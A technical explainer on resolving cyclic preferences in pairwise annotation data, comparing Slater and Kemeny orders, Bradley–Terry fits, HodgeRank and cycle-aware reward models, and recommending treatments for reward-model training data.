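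| Method | Result for the 15 choices |
|---|---|
| Counting wins | A and B tied, then C, then D, then E and F tied |
| Overruling the fewest choices | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| Bradley–Terry | A and B 1.46, C 0.46, D −0.46, E and F −1.46 |
| HodgeRank | A and B 0.50, C 0.17, D −0.17, E and F −0.50 |

### Counting wins

Items A to F have 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins. Because the annotator picked F over A, A has one win fewer and ties with B, and F has one win more and ties with E. The annotator chose A over B and E over F, so breaking each tie by the direct choice restores the original order. Direct choices can't break every tie. In Kendall and Babington Smith's example, biscuit, pear and cheese have two wins each, and the dog's choices among them form a cycle.

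Win counts are also comparable only if every item faces the same opponents. Suppose an annotator chooses A over B, B over C and B over D, and judges no other pairs. B ranks above A, with two wins to one, even though the annotator chose A over B.

### Overruling the fewest choices

A Slater order is a ranking that contradicts as few of the annotator's choices as possible. The number of choices it contradicts is Slater's index, which is 1 for the six items. The choice of F over A is the only one that all four cycles share, so no other single reversal would remove every cycle, and the Slater order is unique.

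The dog's choices have three Slater orders, one for each way of breaking the cycle among biscuit, pear and cheese. A cycle of three items on its own also has three Slater orders, and the choices give no reason to prefer one of them. If a program prints only the first order it finds, the reader won't see that others fit the choices equally well.

In graph terms, we want a minimum feedback arc set, the smallest set of arrows we must reverse to leave no cycle. Lampis (2021), in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP*, notes that this problem is NP-complete even when there is an arrow between every two items. No known algorithm solves every large problem of this kind quickly.

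Finding the order that contradicts the fewest choices is usually feasible for sets that one annotator can judge. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, but a program can work through the million or so subsets instead. For each subset, it stores the fewest choices that any order of those items contradicts. It finds this number by trying each item in last place, counting how many of the others that item beat, adding the number already stored for the others, and keeping the smallest total. The same program can count how many orders tie for best. Judging all 190 pairs would take the annotator far longer than the calculation.

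Splitting the items into groups first also helps. Maas and colleagues use strong components, the largest groups in which a path of wins leads from every item to every other. All cycles lie within these groups, and all choices between any two groups favor the same group, so we can order each group separately. If the annotator had picked C over A instead of F over A, the groups would be A, B and C together, then D, E and F each on its own, and only the first group would need to be ordered.

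For larger sets, a common shortcut is to rank the items by win count, then move one item at a time as long as this reduces the number of contradicted choices. This can stop at an order that is good but not the best. *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2010) describes an exact method that starts from good orders and searches nearby orders.

Checking an answer is also hard. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) shows that it is coNP-hard to confirm that a given order is a Slater order, or that it is the only one. A single better order disproves the first claim, and another equally good order disproves the second. But failing to find such an order in a large set is only weak evidence that none exists.

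### Using the strength of repeated choices

If an annotator judges each pair several times, a Slater order based on the majorities treats a 2–1 majority like a unanimous one. Maas and colleagues give an example with four items and three presentations of each pair:

| Pair | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| W over X | 2 of 3 |
| W over Y | 2 of 3 |
| X over Y | 3 of 3 |
| X over Z | 3 of 3 |
| Y over Z | 3 of 3 |
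| Z over W | 3 of 3 |

The only Slater order is W, X, Y, Z. It contradicts just one majority preference, Z over W, but the annotator chose Z every time the two were compared.

Kemeny's rule counts individual choices instead of majorities. The order W, X, Y, Z contradicts five of the 18 choices, while X, Y, Z, W contradicts four, so Kemeny's rule selects the second order. Ranking by total wins gives a third result, with X first at seven wins, W and Y tied at four, and Z last at three.

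The method of Maas and colleagues gives the same result as Kemeny's rule here. It starts with the unanimous choices and everything they imply by transitivity. It then adds the other majorities from strongest to weakest, reversing any that contradict what is already in place. In the example, the unanimous choices put X above Y, Y above Z and Z above W, so the method reverses both majorities that favour W.

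Maas and colleagues also show that a lexicographic semiorder could produce these choices if the annotator guessed on the two pairs involving W that were too close to decide. In that case, overruling the unanimous choice of Z over W would discard a firm preference in order to keep two guesses.

The method is fast enough to do by hand for 15 items, but it can give too much weight to a slightly larger majority. In another of their examples, 100 items have a settled order, and an annotator compares each with one further item, W, 11 times. W loses 6–5 to every item except the top one, which it beats 7–4. The method adds the 7–4 majority before the 6–5 ones, so it ranks W above all 100 items even though W lost to 99 of them.

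In a single pass, every choice is unanimous by definition. If the choices contain a cycle, the method stops without producing a ranking. For the six items, the method would need repeat passes to show whether the choice of F over A was firm.

### What a Bradley–Terry fit does with a cycle

The usual way to fit a Bradley–Terry model is to choose the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain that these scores make each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number. A's fitted probabilities of winning are 0.50 against B, 0.73 against C, 0.87 against D and 0.95 against each of E and F. They add up to A's four wins.

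If every pair appears equally often, the scores rank the items by number of wins. An item with a higher score has a better chance against every opponent, so it has more expected wins and must have more actual wins. Two items with the same number of wins get the same score, regardless of which one the annotator chose when comparing them. This is why the model gives A and B equal scores.

When choices are repeated, the scores can contradict a majority even without a cycle. Suppose an annotator judges each pair 20 times and chooses A over B 11 times, A over C 11 times and B over C every time. A wins a majority in both of its pairs but has only 22 wins in total to B's 29, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first, while Kemeny's rule ranks A first. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) note in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* that an item that wins all its pairs always comes first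 under Kemeny's rule but may not when items are ranked by total wins.

A single cycle of three items gives all three the same score, since each wins once and loses once. The scores stay equal even if the annotator repeats these choices 20 times. The fitted model then gives each item in a pair a 50% chance of being chosen, although the annotator's choices are completely predictable.

### Why a perfect order has no finite scores

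If an annotator ranks six items without contradiction, the Bradley–Terry fit has no finite solution. The top item has never lost, so raising its score always makes the observed choices more probable. The same happens whenever we can divide the items into two groups and every choice between the groups favored the same group, because raising all of that group's scores together always improves the fit.

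Ford proved in 1957 that the model has finite scores exactly when no such division exists. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates the condition using a graph with an arrow from each item to every item it has beaten at least once. It must be possible to get from any item to any other by following the arrows. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that comparisons can link all the items without meeting this condition.

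Having at least one win and one loss for every item is not enough either. In an example from Butler and Whelan, A and B have each beaten the other once, as have C and D, and A has beaten C once. Neither C nor D has beaten A or B, so the fit gives B a probability of 1 of beating D, although the two were never compared.

In a single pass through all the pairs, Ford's condition holds only if some cycle passes through every item. The model therefore can't be fitted to a single pass without a cycle, even though it can't represent one. Our annotator's choices satisfy the condition because A beat B, B beat C, and so on down to F, which beat A. If A had beaten F instead, the scores in the table would not exist.

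This also means the fit gives finite scores more often for careless annotators. With six items and each pair judged once, someone who tosses a coin satisfies the condition 68% of the time, while someone with a settled ranking and a 10% error rate satisfies it only 16% of the time. Repeating the pairs helps, because an annotator who reverses a choice produces an arrow in each direction. If they do this at least once for every pair of neighbours in the ranking, the scores will be finite even without a cycle.

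Regularisation also produces finite scores, by penalising extreme values or adding a few imaginary choices, but the gaps between scores then depend partly on the size of the penalty or the number of choices added. If an annotator judges one pair and chooses A over B, adding half a win to each side makes the odds 1.5 to 0.5 and the score difference ln 3, or about 1.1. Adding a tenth of a win to each side instead makes the odds 1.1 to 0.1 and the difference ln 11, or about 2.4. The annotator's choice is the same in both cases, so a gap between regularised scores from a single pass is weak evidence of how strong a preference is.

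A tie option also makes finite scores more likely. The simplest way to include a tie is to count it as half a win for each item, which adds an arrow in each direction. Butler and Whelan say this can work well if we only want to estimate the scores. They also describe Davidson's version of the model, which estimates how readily the annotator declares ties. If the annotator has judged every pair equally often, Davidson's version orders the items by their wins plus half their ties.

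### Splitting the choices with HodgeRank

Jiang and colleagues developed HodgeRank to produce a ranking and measure how well it fits the choices. It separates the choices into a part that scores can reproduce and a remainder. Kaiser and Serlin, in *Contributions to the Method of Paired Comparisons*, also combine least-squares scores with a measure of consistency. Their method allows for a great deal of missing data, and they illustrate it by rating university football teams.

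We code each choice as 1 for the chosen item and −1 for the rejected one, then find the scores that minimise the sum of squared gaps between the score differences and these codes. When the annotator has judged every pair once, each item's score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of items. A has four wins and one loss, so its score is 3/6, or 0.5. These scores again rank the items by number of wins.

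The remainder is the sum of the squared gaps between the score differences and the codes. A's score is 1 higher than F's, but the code for A against F is −1, so the gap is 2 and its square is 4. Over all 15 pairs, the squared gaps add up to 8.67. The squared codes add up to 15, so the remainder is 58% of the total. Almost half of the remainder comes from A against F, which makes the odd choice easy to find.

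There is a simple connection between the remainder and the number of circular triads. If we add up the three codes around a triad, we get 3 or −3 for a circular triad and 1 or −1 for any other. The squares of these sums are 9 and 1. Adding them over all triads gives C(n,3) + 8T, where T is the number of circular triads. Score differences cancel out around a triad, so the whole sum comes from the remainder. In a complete design it is n times the remainder, which gives

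remainder = (C(n,3) + 8T)/n.

For six items in perfect order, the remainder is 20/6, or 3.33. It is not zero because the codes record which item won but not by how much. If A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, A should be 2 above C, but the code for A against C can only be 1. A perfect order of six items therefore leaves 22% of the total unexplained, and this share rises towards a third as the number of items grows.

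Our annotator's 58% should be compared with 22% for a perfect order and an average of 67% for an annotator choosing at random, rather than with zero. For a single complete pass, the total remainder depends only on the number of items and the number of circular triads, so it gives no information beyond the cycle count, but the gaps for individual pairs show where the contradictions are.

HodgeRank is more useful for repeated choices or ratings of strength. If each pair is coded as log-odds, choice probabilities that follow the Bradley–Terry model leave no remainder, because their log-odds sum to zero around every triad. But a pair in which every choice went the same way has infinite log-odds, so small samples need some adjustment.

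When some pairs are missing, HodgeRank also separates cycles within triads from longer ones. If four items form a cycle and the other two pairs were never judged, HodgeRank gives all four items a score of zero and assigns the whole remainder to the four-item cycle.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that if most of the remainder comes from triads, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable but the order of widely separated ones can be trusted. This rule is risky for one annotator's complete set of choices, because every cycle in such a set shows up in the triads, including those caused by a reversal between the top and bottom items.

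### Matching the method to the cause

If the cycle came from a slip, and slips are equally likely on every pair, a Slater order is the best guess at the true order. If each choice is wrong with probability e, and the true order contradicts d of the 15 choices, the probability of getting those choices is eᵈ(1 − e)¹⁵⁻ᵈ. When e is below one half, this is highest for the order with the fewest contradictions. Shah and colleagues describe research that assumes only that each choice agrees with the true order with a probability at least some fixed amount above one half. Under this weaker assumption, fast algorithms can recover the order approximately.

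The Bradley–Terry model assumes that mistakes mostly happen between items with similar scores, so a choice of F over A lowers A's estimated score and raises F's. This is reasonable if the annotator weighed the two items and found the choice difficult. If they pressed the wrong button, lowering A's score to match B's is a mistake. Showing the annotator A and F again would help distinguish these explanations.

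When an annotator's preferences change between choices, a single ranking may not match her preferences at any time. For the adviser who chooses the nearest meeting place, win counts, Bradley–Terry and HodgeRank all give the three places equal scores. Her majorities have three Slater orders, which happen to be her rankings for Monday, Wednesday and Friday, so any one of them would be right on one teaching day in three. A separate ranking for each day is better, or for each session if we don't know what changed.

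If the annotator follows a cyclic rule, every ranking contradicts at least one choice they meant to make. Jiang and colleagues warn against assuming that the cyclic part of the data is noise. If that part is large, they see no reason to think the scores are more informative than the cycles. Nurmi (2014), in *Are we done with preference rankings?*, argues that intransitive preferences can be reasonable and proposes basing collective decisions on each person's pairwise choices instead of rankings. This approach doesn't require removing the cycles from individual choices first.

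### When to report a tie or a partial order

Equal scores do not always mean that the annotator is indifferent. In the table, A and B have equal scores although the annotator chose A over B. Similarly, an annotator who repeats the same three-item cycle every time has a clear preference in every pair. Reporting a tie is reasonable if the annotator declared one or chose each item about equally often when the pair was repeated. Otherwise, a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves the rest open, is more accurate.

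One way to build a partial order is to rank the strong components but not the items within them. Butler and Whelan use a similar grouping when the Bradley–Terry model has no finite scores. If the annotator had picked C over A, then A, B and C would form an unordered group, followed by D, E and F. But for the annotator who picked F over A, all six items belong to one group, so a single slip leaves nothing ranked. This approach is best when there is reason to think the cycles are genuine.

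Another option is to keep only what all the Slater orders agree on. For the dog, this puts meat first and chocolate second, then biscuit, pear and cheese as an unordered group, and apple last. This option helps less when there is only one Slater order, since that order may still be wrong. If all 720 orders of six items are equally likely to begin with and the error rate is 10%, the order from A to F has only a 56% chance of being right, given our annotator's choices. The chance would be the same to the nearest percent if the annotator had also chosen A over F.

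The same calculation gives a third kind of partial order. The chance that A belongs above F is about 99%, even though the annotator chose F over A. Items two or more places apart have at least a 97% chance of being in the right order, but neighbours have only about a 90% chance. If we want to be 95% sure of each pair we report, we should rank A above C but leave the order of A and B open. Repeated comparisons would let us estimate the annotator's error rate instead of assuming it, and could settle some of the open pairs.

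## Preparing reward-model training data that contain cycles

Developers train a reward model directly on pairs, so they don't need to turn an annotator's choices into a ranking first. They still have to decide what to do with choices that form a cycle. The simplest option is to ask the annotator again, and the most drastic is to replace the reward model with one that can represent cycles.

### Asking again

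Suppose an annotator with a 10% error rate judges each pair three times and we keep the majority answer. That answer is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong, which has probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.

If the annotator has a settled ranking, the share of circular triads falls from 9% to 2.7% (0.028 × 0.972). A third answer is unnecessary when the first two agree, so each pair needs 2.18 judgments on average.

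Majority answers do not reduce cycles that have other causes:

| Cause | Circular triads, one answer per pair | Circular triads, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Slips, 10% error rate | 9% | 2.7% |
| Guessing on all three pairs | 25% | 25% |
| A new ranking for each choice, like the adviser's | 33% | 42% |
| A cyclic rule, 10% error rate | 73% | 92% |

If an annotator is equally likely to pick either option, the majority of three answers is also equally likely to favour either one. The adviser picks A over B two thirds of the time, so the majority of three answers favours A 74% of the time, and her cycle appears more often. A team that sees more cycles after repeating the questions and taking the majority answer should therefore stop treating them as slips.

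Some studies that used paired comparison to value goods asked people to repeat choices. In Peterson and Brown's study, people reversed most of the choices that had violated transitivity. Brown and others found in 2006 that people were more likely to reverse choices that were inconsistent with their others than choices that were consistent. Slips would produce this pattern, because circular triads contain more mistakes. At a 10% error rate, someone with a settled ranking would reverse 39% of the choices in circular triads and 16% of the rest. The 2006 study also found more inconsistency in choices involving public goods than in choices between private ones, and the gap lasted throughout the experiment. Re-asking may therefore leave more cycles when the items are hard to value.

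Re-asking only the circular triads costs much less than re-asking every pair, but it leaves most of the errors in the data. Suppose a team has 1,000 separate triads from annotators who each have a settled ranking and make errors 10% of the time. About 300 of the 3,000 choices are wrong, but only about 99 of these are in circular triads. Re-asking each pair in those triads until two answers agree takes about 376 extra judgments and leaves about 222 errors in the full dataset. Doing the same for every pair takes about 3,540 extra judgments and leaves about 84 errors. At two minutes per judgment and $14 an hour, the first method costs about $175 and the second about $1,650.

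Re-asking only the circular triads removes more errors per dollar, but it leaves all the errors in transitive triads. It can also make the data look better than they are, since few cycles will remain even though the error rate is still 7.4%. A reasonable compromise is to re-ask the circular triads along with a random sample of the others, and to use the sample to estimate how many errors remain.

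The team should also fix the number of repeats in advance and keep every answer. If it re-asks a triad until the cycle disappears, an annotator who always guesses has a 94% chance of producing a ranking within two further passes.

### Deleting or reversing a choice

If the annotator is no longer available, the team can remove the cycle by deleting a choice. A three-item cycle fits three orders equally well, as the previous section showed, and the deleted choice determines which order remains. If the choices are A over B, B over C and C over A, deleting C over A leaves the order A, B, C. Reversing C over A gives the same order but adds a judgment that the annotator never made. The difference is smaller for a Bradley–Terry reward model, which predicts A over C even after the deletion because the remaining choices put A's score above B's and B's above C's.

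With more than three responses, one choice may belong to more cycles than any other. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) uses this to clean an AI judge's preferences before they reach the training algorithm. The judge compares every pair of responses to a question. The method records each win as an arrow in a graph, leaves out ties, and then aims to remove the arrows that belong to the most cycles. For the annotator who ranked six items from A to F but picked F over A, that choice belongs to four circular triads, while the choice of A over B belongs to only one. The method would therefore drop F over A, which is right if the choice was a slip, but would discard the best evidence in the set if it was the annotator's firmest choice.

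In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a filter of this kind with a control. They had Qwen2.5-Max, a large language model, compare pairs of responses from 14 other models in both orders, and they counted a pair as tied if the model's choice changed with the order. Within each group of responses linked by cycles, they ranked the responses by number of wins, treated those with equal wins as tied, and kept only the judgments that matched this ranking. They then trained a smaller judge on the remaining data, about 80% of the original.

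Filtering reduced the share of responses that belonged to a group with non-transitive preferences. When training and testing used the same sets of questions, this share averaged 59.9% without filtering and 46.7% with it. Deleting a random 20% of the data instead gave 60.1%, so the improvement came from which judgments the filter removed, not from the smaller dataset. Across all combinations of training and test sets, filtering reduced the share from 64.3% to 50.5%.

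The improvement in accuracy was much smaller. Agreement with human annotators rose from 66.5% to 67.1%, a difference of about four questions out of roughly 650. The larger judge that produced the training data agreed with humans 68.9% of the time, even though its preferences were less transitive than the filtered judge's. For a reward model, only agreement matters, because its scores cannot produce a cycle.

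*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* reports that removing cycles improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and infers that most of the cycles were noise. The improvements are a good reason to consider filtering AI judgments, but they are weaker evidence that most of the cycles were noise. All three tasks favour a consistent order, so removing cycles could help even if the judge would have repeated the same cycles every time.

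Deleting whole circular triads can make the data overstate how reliably an annotator tells some items apart. For example, an annotator with the ranking A, B, C and a 10% error rate chooses the better item in 90% of cases for every pair before deletion. After deletion, the order stays the same and the rate is still 90% for A against B and B against C, but it rises to 98% for A against C, because most errors on A against C create a cycle, while most errors on the other pairs do not.

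### Keeping the choices, with ties or soft labels

A team can also leave the cycle in the data. For a choice of A over B, the usual training loss is

−ln P(A over B) = ln(1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the scores. The loss shrinks as the chosen response moves further ahead. A three-item cycle on its own gives all three responses the same score, as the previous section showed, so each choice has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

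Suppose A, B and C start with scores of 1, 0 and −1. The losses are 0.31 for A over B, 0.31 for B over C and 2.13 for C over A, a total of 2.75. The total would be 2.08 if the scores were equal. Training therefore lowers A's score and raises C's until all three scores are equal, unless other data keep them apart.

Relabelling the three choices as ties would not change this. A tie counts as half a choice in each direction. Reversing a choice adds the score difference (chosen minus rejected) to its loss, so relabelling it as a tie adds half that difference. The differences sum to zero around the cycle, so in a Bradley–Terry reward model three ties have the same total loss as the three-item cycle for every set of scores.

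Keeping a cycle is a sensible default if the annotator was nearly indifferent, since equal scores are then correct. If the cycle came from a slip, its three pairs wrongly imply that the responses are equally good. Over many triads, though, slips do not change the fitted order. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C but errs on 10% of the comparisons for each pair, the fitted model still puts A first and C last. It predicts that A beats B and B beats C 84% of the time each, and that A beats C 96% of the time.

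Soft labels are useful when the team has repeated answers. Instead of recording a winner, we record the share q of answers that favoured A and use the loss

−q ln P(A over B) − (1 − q) ln P(B over A).

A soft label q is the fraction of an annotator's repeated choices that favour one response in a pair. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals q. Suppose an annotator judged each pair three times, choosing A over B and B over C every time, and C over A twice. The majorities form a cycle, so a model trained on hard labels gives all three responses the same score. Soft labels preserve all nine choices, in which A wins four times, B three and C two. A model trained on them ranks the responses A, B, C, with a gap of about 0.47 between neighbouring scores, because the annotator was more consistent in choosing A over B and B over C than C over A.

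If the aim is to model one annotator, the share q should come from that annotator's repeated answers. A share of two thirds from three different people may reflect three firm opinions, and a single soft label does not distinguish this from one person answering inconsistently.

Some training methods keep noisy choices but are designed to limit the harm they do. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) compares one such method with 14 others on three preference datasets. It sets each response's true label by whether its rating is above or below the average, then flips some of these labels. Labels built this way contain no cyclic preferences, so the experiments test resistance to slips and give no evidence that such methods would handle a cyclic rule well.

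### Splitting the question by criterion

If an annotator repeatedly produces the same cycle, they may be using different criteria for different pairs. The annotator in the first section produced a cycle among three responses by deciding on clarity whenever the accuracy ratings were close. R1, R2 and R3 scored 6, 7 and 8 for accuracy and 9, 7 and 5 for clarity. The annotator can rank the responses from best to worst as R3, R2, R1 when asked only about accuracy, and as R1, R2, R3 when asked only about clarity. Both orders are transitive, so the team can represent every answer by training one reward model for each criterion.

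Training a language model still requires combining the two rewards. If we add the ratings, R1 comes first when accuracy counts less than twice as much as clarity, and R3 comes first when it counts more than twice as much. At exactly twice, all three responses score 21. By choosing the weights, the developer makes a trade-off that the annotator used to make. This choice has the advantage of being open to discussion, but the weighted sum does not reproduce the annotator's rule.

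Splitting the question doubles the number of judgments and works best with a tie option. The annotator did not trust accuracy differences of 1, so without a tie option they might have to guess about accuracy on two of the three pairs, and those guesses could create a new cycle.

The same approach works when preferences change with circumstances. If a team records the day the adviser made each choice and includes it in the prompt, a reward model can learn a separate ranking for each day. For AI responses, the relevant circumstance might be the annotator's task or the reader they had in mind. The team again has to know or guess what changed.

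### Models that can represent a cycle

Some preference models give each response several numbers instead of one score. In the General Preference Model, which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduced, the simplest version gives response A the numbers x_A and y_A. The log-odds that A beats B are

s(A over B) = x_A y_B − y_A x_B.

Swapping A and B changes the formula's sign, a property called skew symmetry, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. If y is 1 for every response, the formula becomes x_A − x_B, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

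We can picture each response as an arrow from the centre of a circle. If A, B and C have arrows of length 1 at 0°, 120° and 240°, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are all sin 120°, or 0.87, so each of these choices has a probability of 70%. Multiplying the log-odds by 5 raises this to 99%. Larger versions of the model give each response several arrows and add up the results, with weights that depend on the prompt.

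A model that takes two responses as input together can also represent cycles, but it must process every pair, and its output may depend on the order of the two responses. The General Preference Model processes each response only once.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tested the new model on the UltraFeedback cycles described earlier, which switch criterion from one pair to the next. It predicted 100% of the choices in all four datasets, while the Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. A ranking can match at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so no model with one score per response could have exceeded 67% on complete cycles. The results confirm that the new model can fit cycles. But separate Bradley–Terry models for each criterion could also fit these choices, because the cycles disappear once each pair is labeled with its criterion.

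The simplest version cannot represent a cycle and a response that beats everything in it. To beat all three members, the extra response would need all their arrows within the same half of the circle, but a cycle needs them spread around it. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which adds an ordinary reward:

s(A over B) = r_A − r_B + v_AᵀWv_B.

Here r_A is A's reward, v_A is a list of numbers describing A, and W is a matrix that makes the last term change sign when A and B swap places. The rewards can rank one response above the responses in a cycle, while the last term represents the cycle itself. HodgeRank makes a similar split.

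The last term is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. Otherwise, it is positive for some responses and negative for others when they are compared with the average response, so it acts partly as a second reward. Huang and colleagues checked this for one of their models and found an average of (0.13, −0.51). This average has length 0.53, which is far from zero given that every vector had length 1. The researchers acknowledge that the supposedly cyclic part may capture some of the ranking.

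### Nash learning from human feedback

A preference model with cycles does not say which response is best, so developers also need a different training goal. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed one called Nash learning from human feedback. In this method, a policy is the set of probabilities with which a language model gives each response. Nash learning looks for the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

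max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′).

The solution wins at least half the time against any other policy. If three responses form a cycle with equal probabilities, the solution produces each one a third of the time.

When the probabilities in a cycle are unequal, a Bradley–Terry reward model and the Nash policy can favour different responses. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives A the highest score because A has the most expected wins. A language model that maximised this reward would always give A, even though the annotator usually prefers C to A. The Nash policy gives C two thirds of the time, and A and B a sixth each. It wins half the time against each response.

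Liu and colleagues prove that the Nash policy uses a single response exactly when, for every other response, a majority prefers the single response to it. Otherwise, if there are no tied pairs, the policy mixes at least three responses. They see mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences in a group. For a single annotator, the benefit of mixing depends on what caused the cycle. An annotator whose preferences are cyclic loses little from a mixture, but if the cycle came from a mistaken choice, the policy will often give a response that the annotator considers worse.

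Practical versions of Nash learning add a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Koriyama and Liang show that with this penalty, Nash learning stays close to ordinary reward-based training when preferences are nearly transitive. In one natural algorithm, the first step approximately gives the reward-based solution, with each response's average preference as its reward, and the cycles have their main effect at the second step. "Nearly transitive" here means that for every pair of responses, the preference is close to the difference between their rewards, so a dataset with few cycles can still fail the condition if one of them is strong.

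Koriyama and Liang also question whether planning for the strongest opponent is too pessimistic for language models. They propose repeatedly moving from the current response to another, with a higher probability of moving to responses that people prefer to it. If the cycle has equal probabilities and the original model gives the three responses equally often, this method also ends up giving each a third of the time.

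### Do the gains come from cyclic preferences?

Models that allow cycles have often scored higher than Bradley–Terry models on standard tests. The table gives average scores, with ranges where the researchers tried several model sizes.

| Test and base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid Reward-Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B-it | 74.9% | 80.3–82.3% | Not part of that study |
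| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.6% | 91.4–91.9% | Not part of that study |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B-it | 55.9% | 55.3–56.4% | 57.1–57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.1% | 69.7–70.1% | 70.7–71.0% |

These gains are poor evidence of cyclic preferences. In RewardBench, a model picks the better of two responses, and in RewardBench 2 it mostly picks the best of four. A model could do both tasks perfectly with one good score per response, without representing any cycles. The extra numbers may simply help the model learn that score.

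The size of the gains also varies. The General Preference Model beat Bradley–Terry by more than five points with Gemma on RewardBench, but the two were level when Huang and colleagues trained all the models themselves and used RewardBench 2. Their own model beat the better of the two by 1.2 points with Gemma and 0.9 with Llama. Removing one of its design features raised the larger Llama version's score by 0.6 points, so small differences may depend on details unrelated to cycles.

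The next table shows another problem, in the results from training language models. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* used each preference model to train Llama-3-8B for three rounds, and GPT-4-Turbo then judged the trained model's responses against its own. SPPO and GPO are training algorithms. The length-controlled figures correct for GPT-4-Turbo's bias toward longer responses.

| Preference model size and algorithm | Win rate, Bradley–Terry | Win rate, General Preference Model | Length-controlled, Bradley–Terry | Length-controlled, General Preference Model |
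|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% |

In every row, the General Preference Model has the higher raw win rate but the lower length-controlled win rate. Its responses were longer, by 65% in the last row, so much of its advantage in raw win rate may come from length.

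Huang and colleagues did better on length-controlled tests. With Gemma-2B-it as the preference model, their full method reached 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 43% for SPPO with the same preference model. But the full method also changes the weights during training, multiplying the reward part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t in round t. The cyclic part has no weight in the first round, and in the third it has 42% of its normal weight while the reward part has 158%. It is therefore hard to attribute the extra gain to cyclic preferences.

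For a more direct test, we could adjust the vectors to average to zero, so that the cyclic part contains no ranking, and check whether this part predicts cycles that the same person repeats in new sessions. This would require repeated judgments of complete triads of AI responses. Until someone runs such a test, extra flexibility is the simpler explanation for the gains.

### Choosing a treatment

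For most projects, repeating a sample of the comparisons and keeping the remaining choices seems the best starting point. It costs little, and a Bradley–Terry model already treats an isolated cycle as three ties. Deletion makes more sense for AI judges, where some evidence suggests it helps, than for a small set of human choices that the team could check. A model that allows cycles is worth the extra work only if the same cycles recur and separate criteria do not explain them.

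| What the team finds | Treatment | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A cycle in a single pass, and the annotator is available | Re-ask all three pairs, along with a random sample of transitive triads | Errors remain in the transitive triads outside the sample |
| A cycle in a single pass, and the annotator is not available | Keep the choices | If the cycle was a slip, it hides a real difference |
| A slip: the cycle disappears and the new answers agree | Use the majority answer for each pair | Three answers can still contain two errors |
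| Near-indifference: the annotator often reverses the choice | Record a tie, or a soft label from the repeated answers | A soft label from few answers is imprecise |
| A changing preference: answers agree within sessions but differ between them | Record what changed and include it in the prompt | The team may identify the wrong circumstance |
| A recurring cycle that separate criteria explain | Ask about each criterion and train a reward model for each | The developer has to choose the weights |
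| A recurring cycle that no criterion explains | Keep every choice and compare a model that allows cycles with a Bradley–Terry model | Better test scores may come from extra flexibility |
| A cycle only in the pooled choices of several annotators | Keep the annotators' identities and model their differences, or use Nash learning | The team may mistake disagreement for inconsistency |
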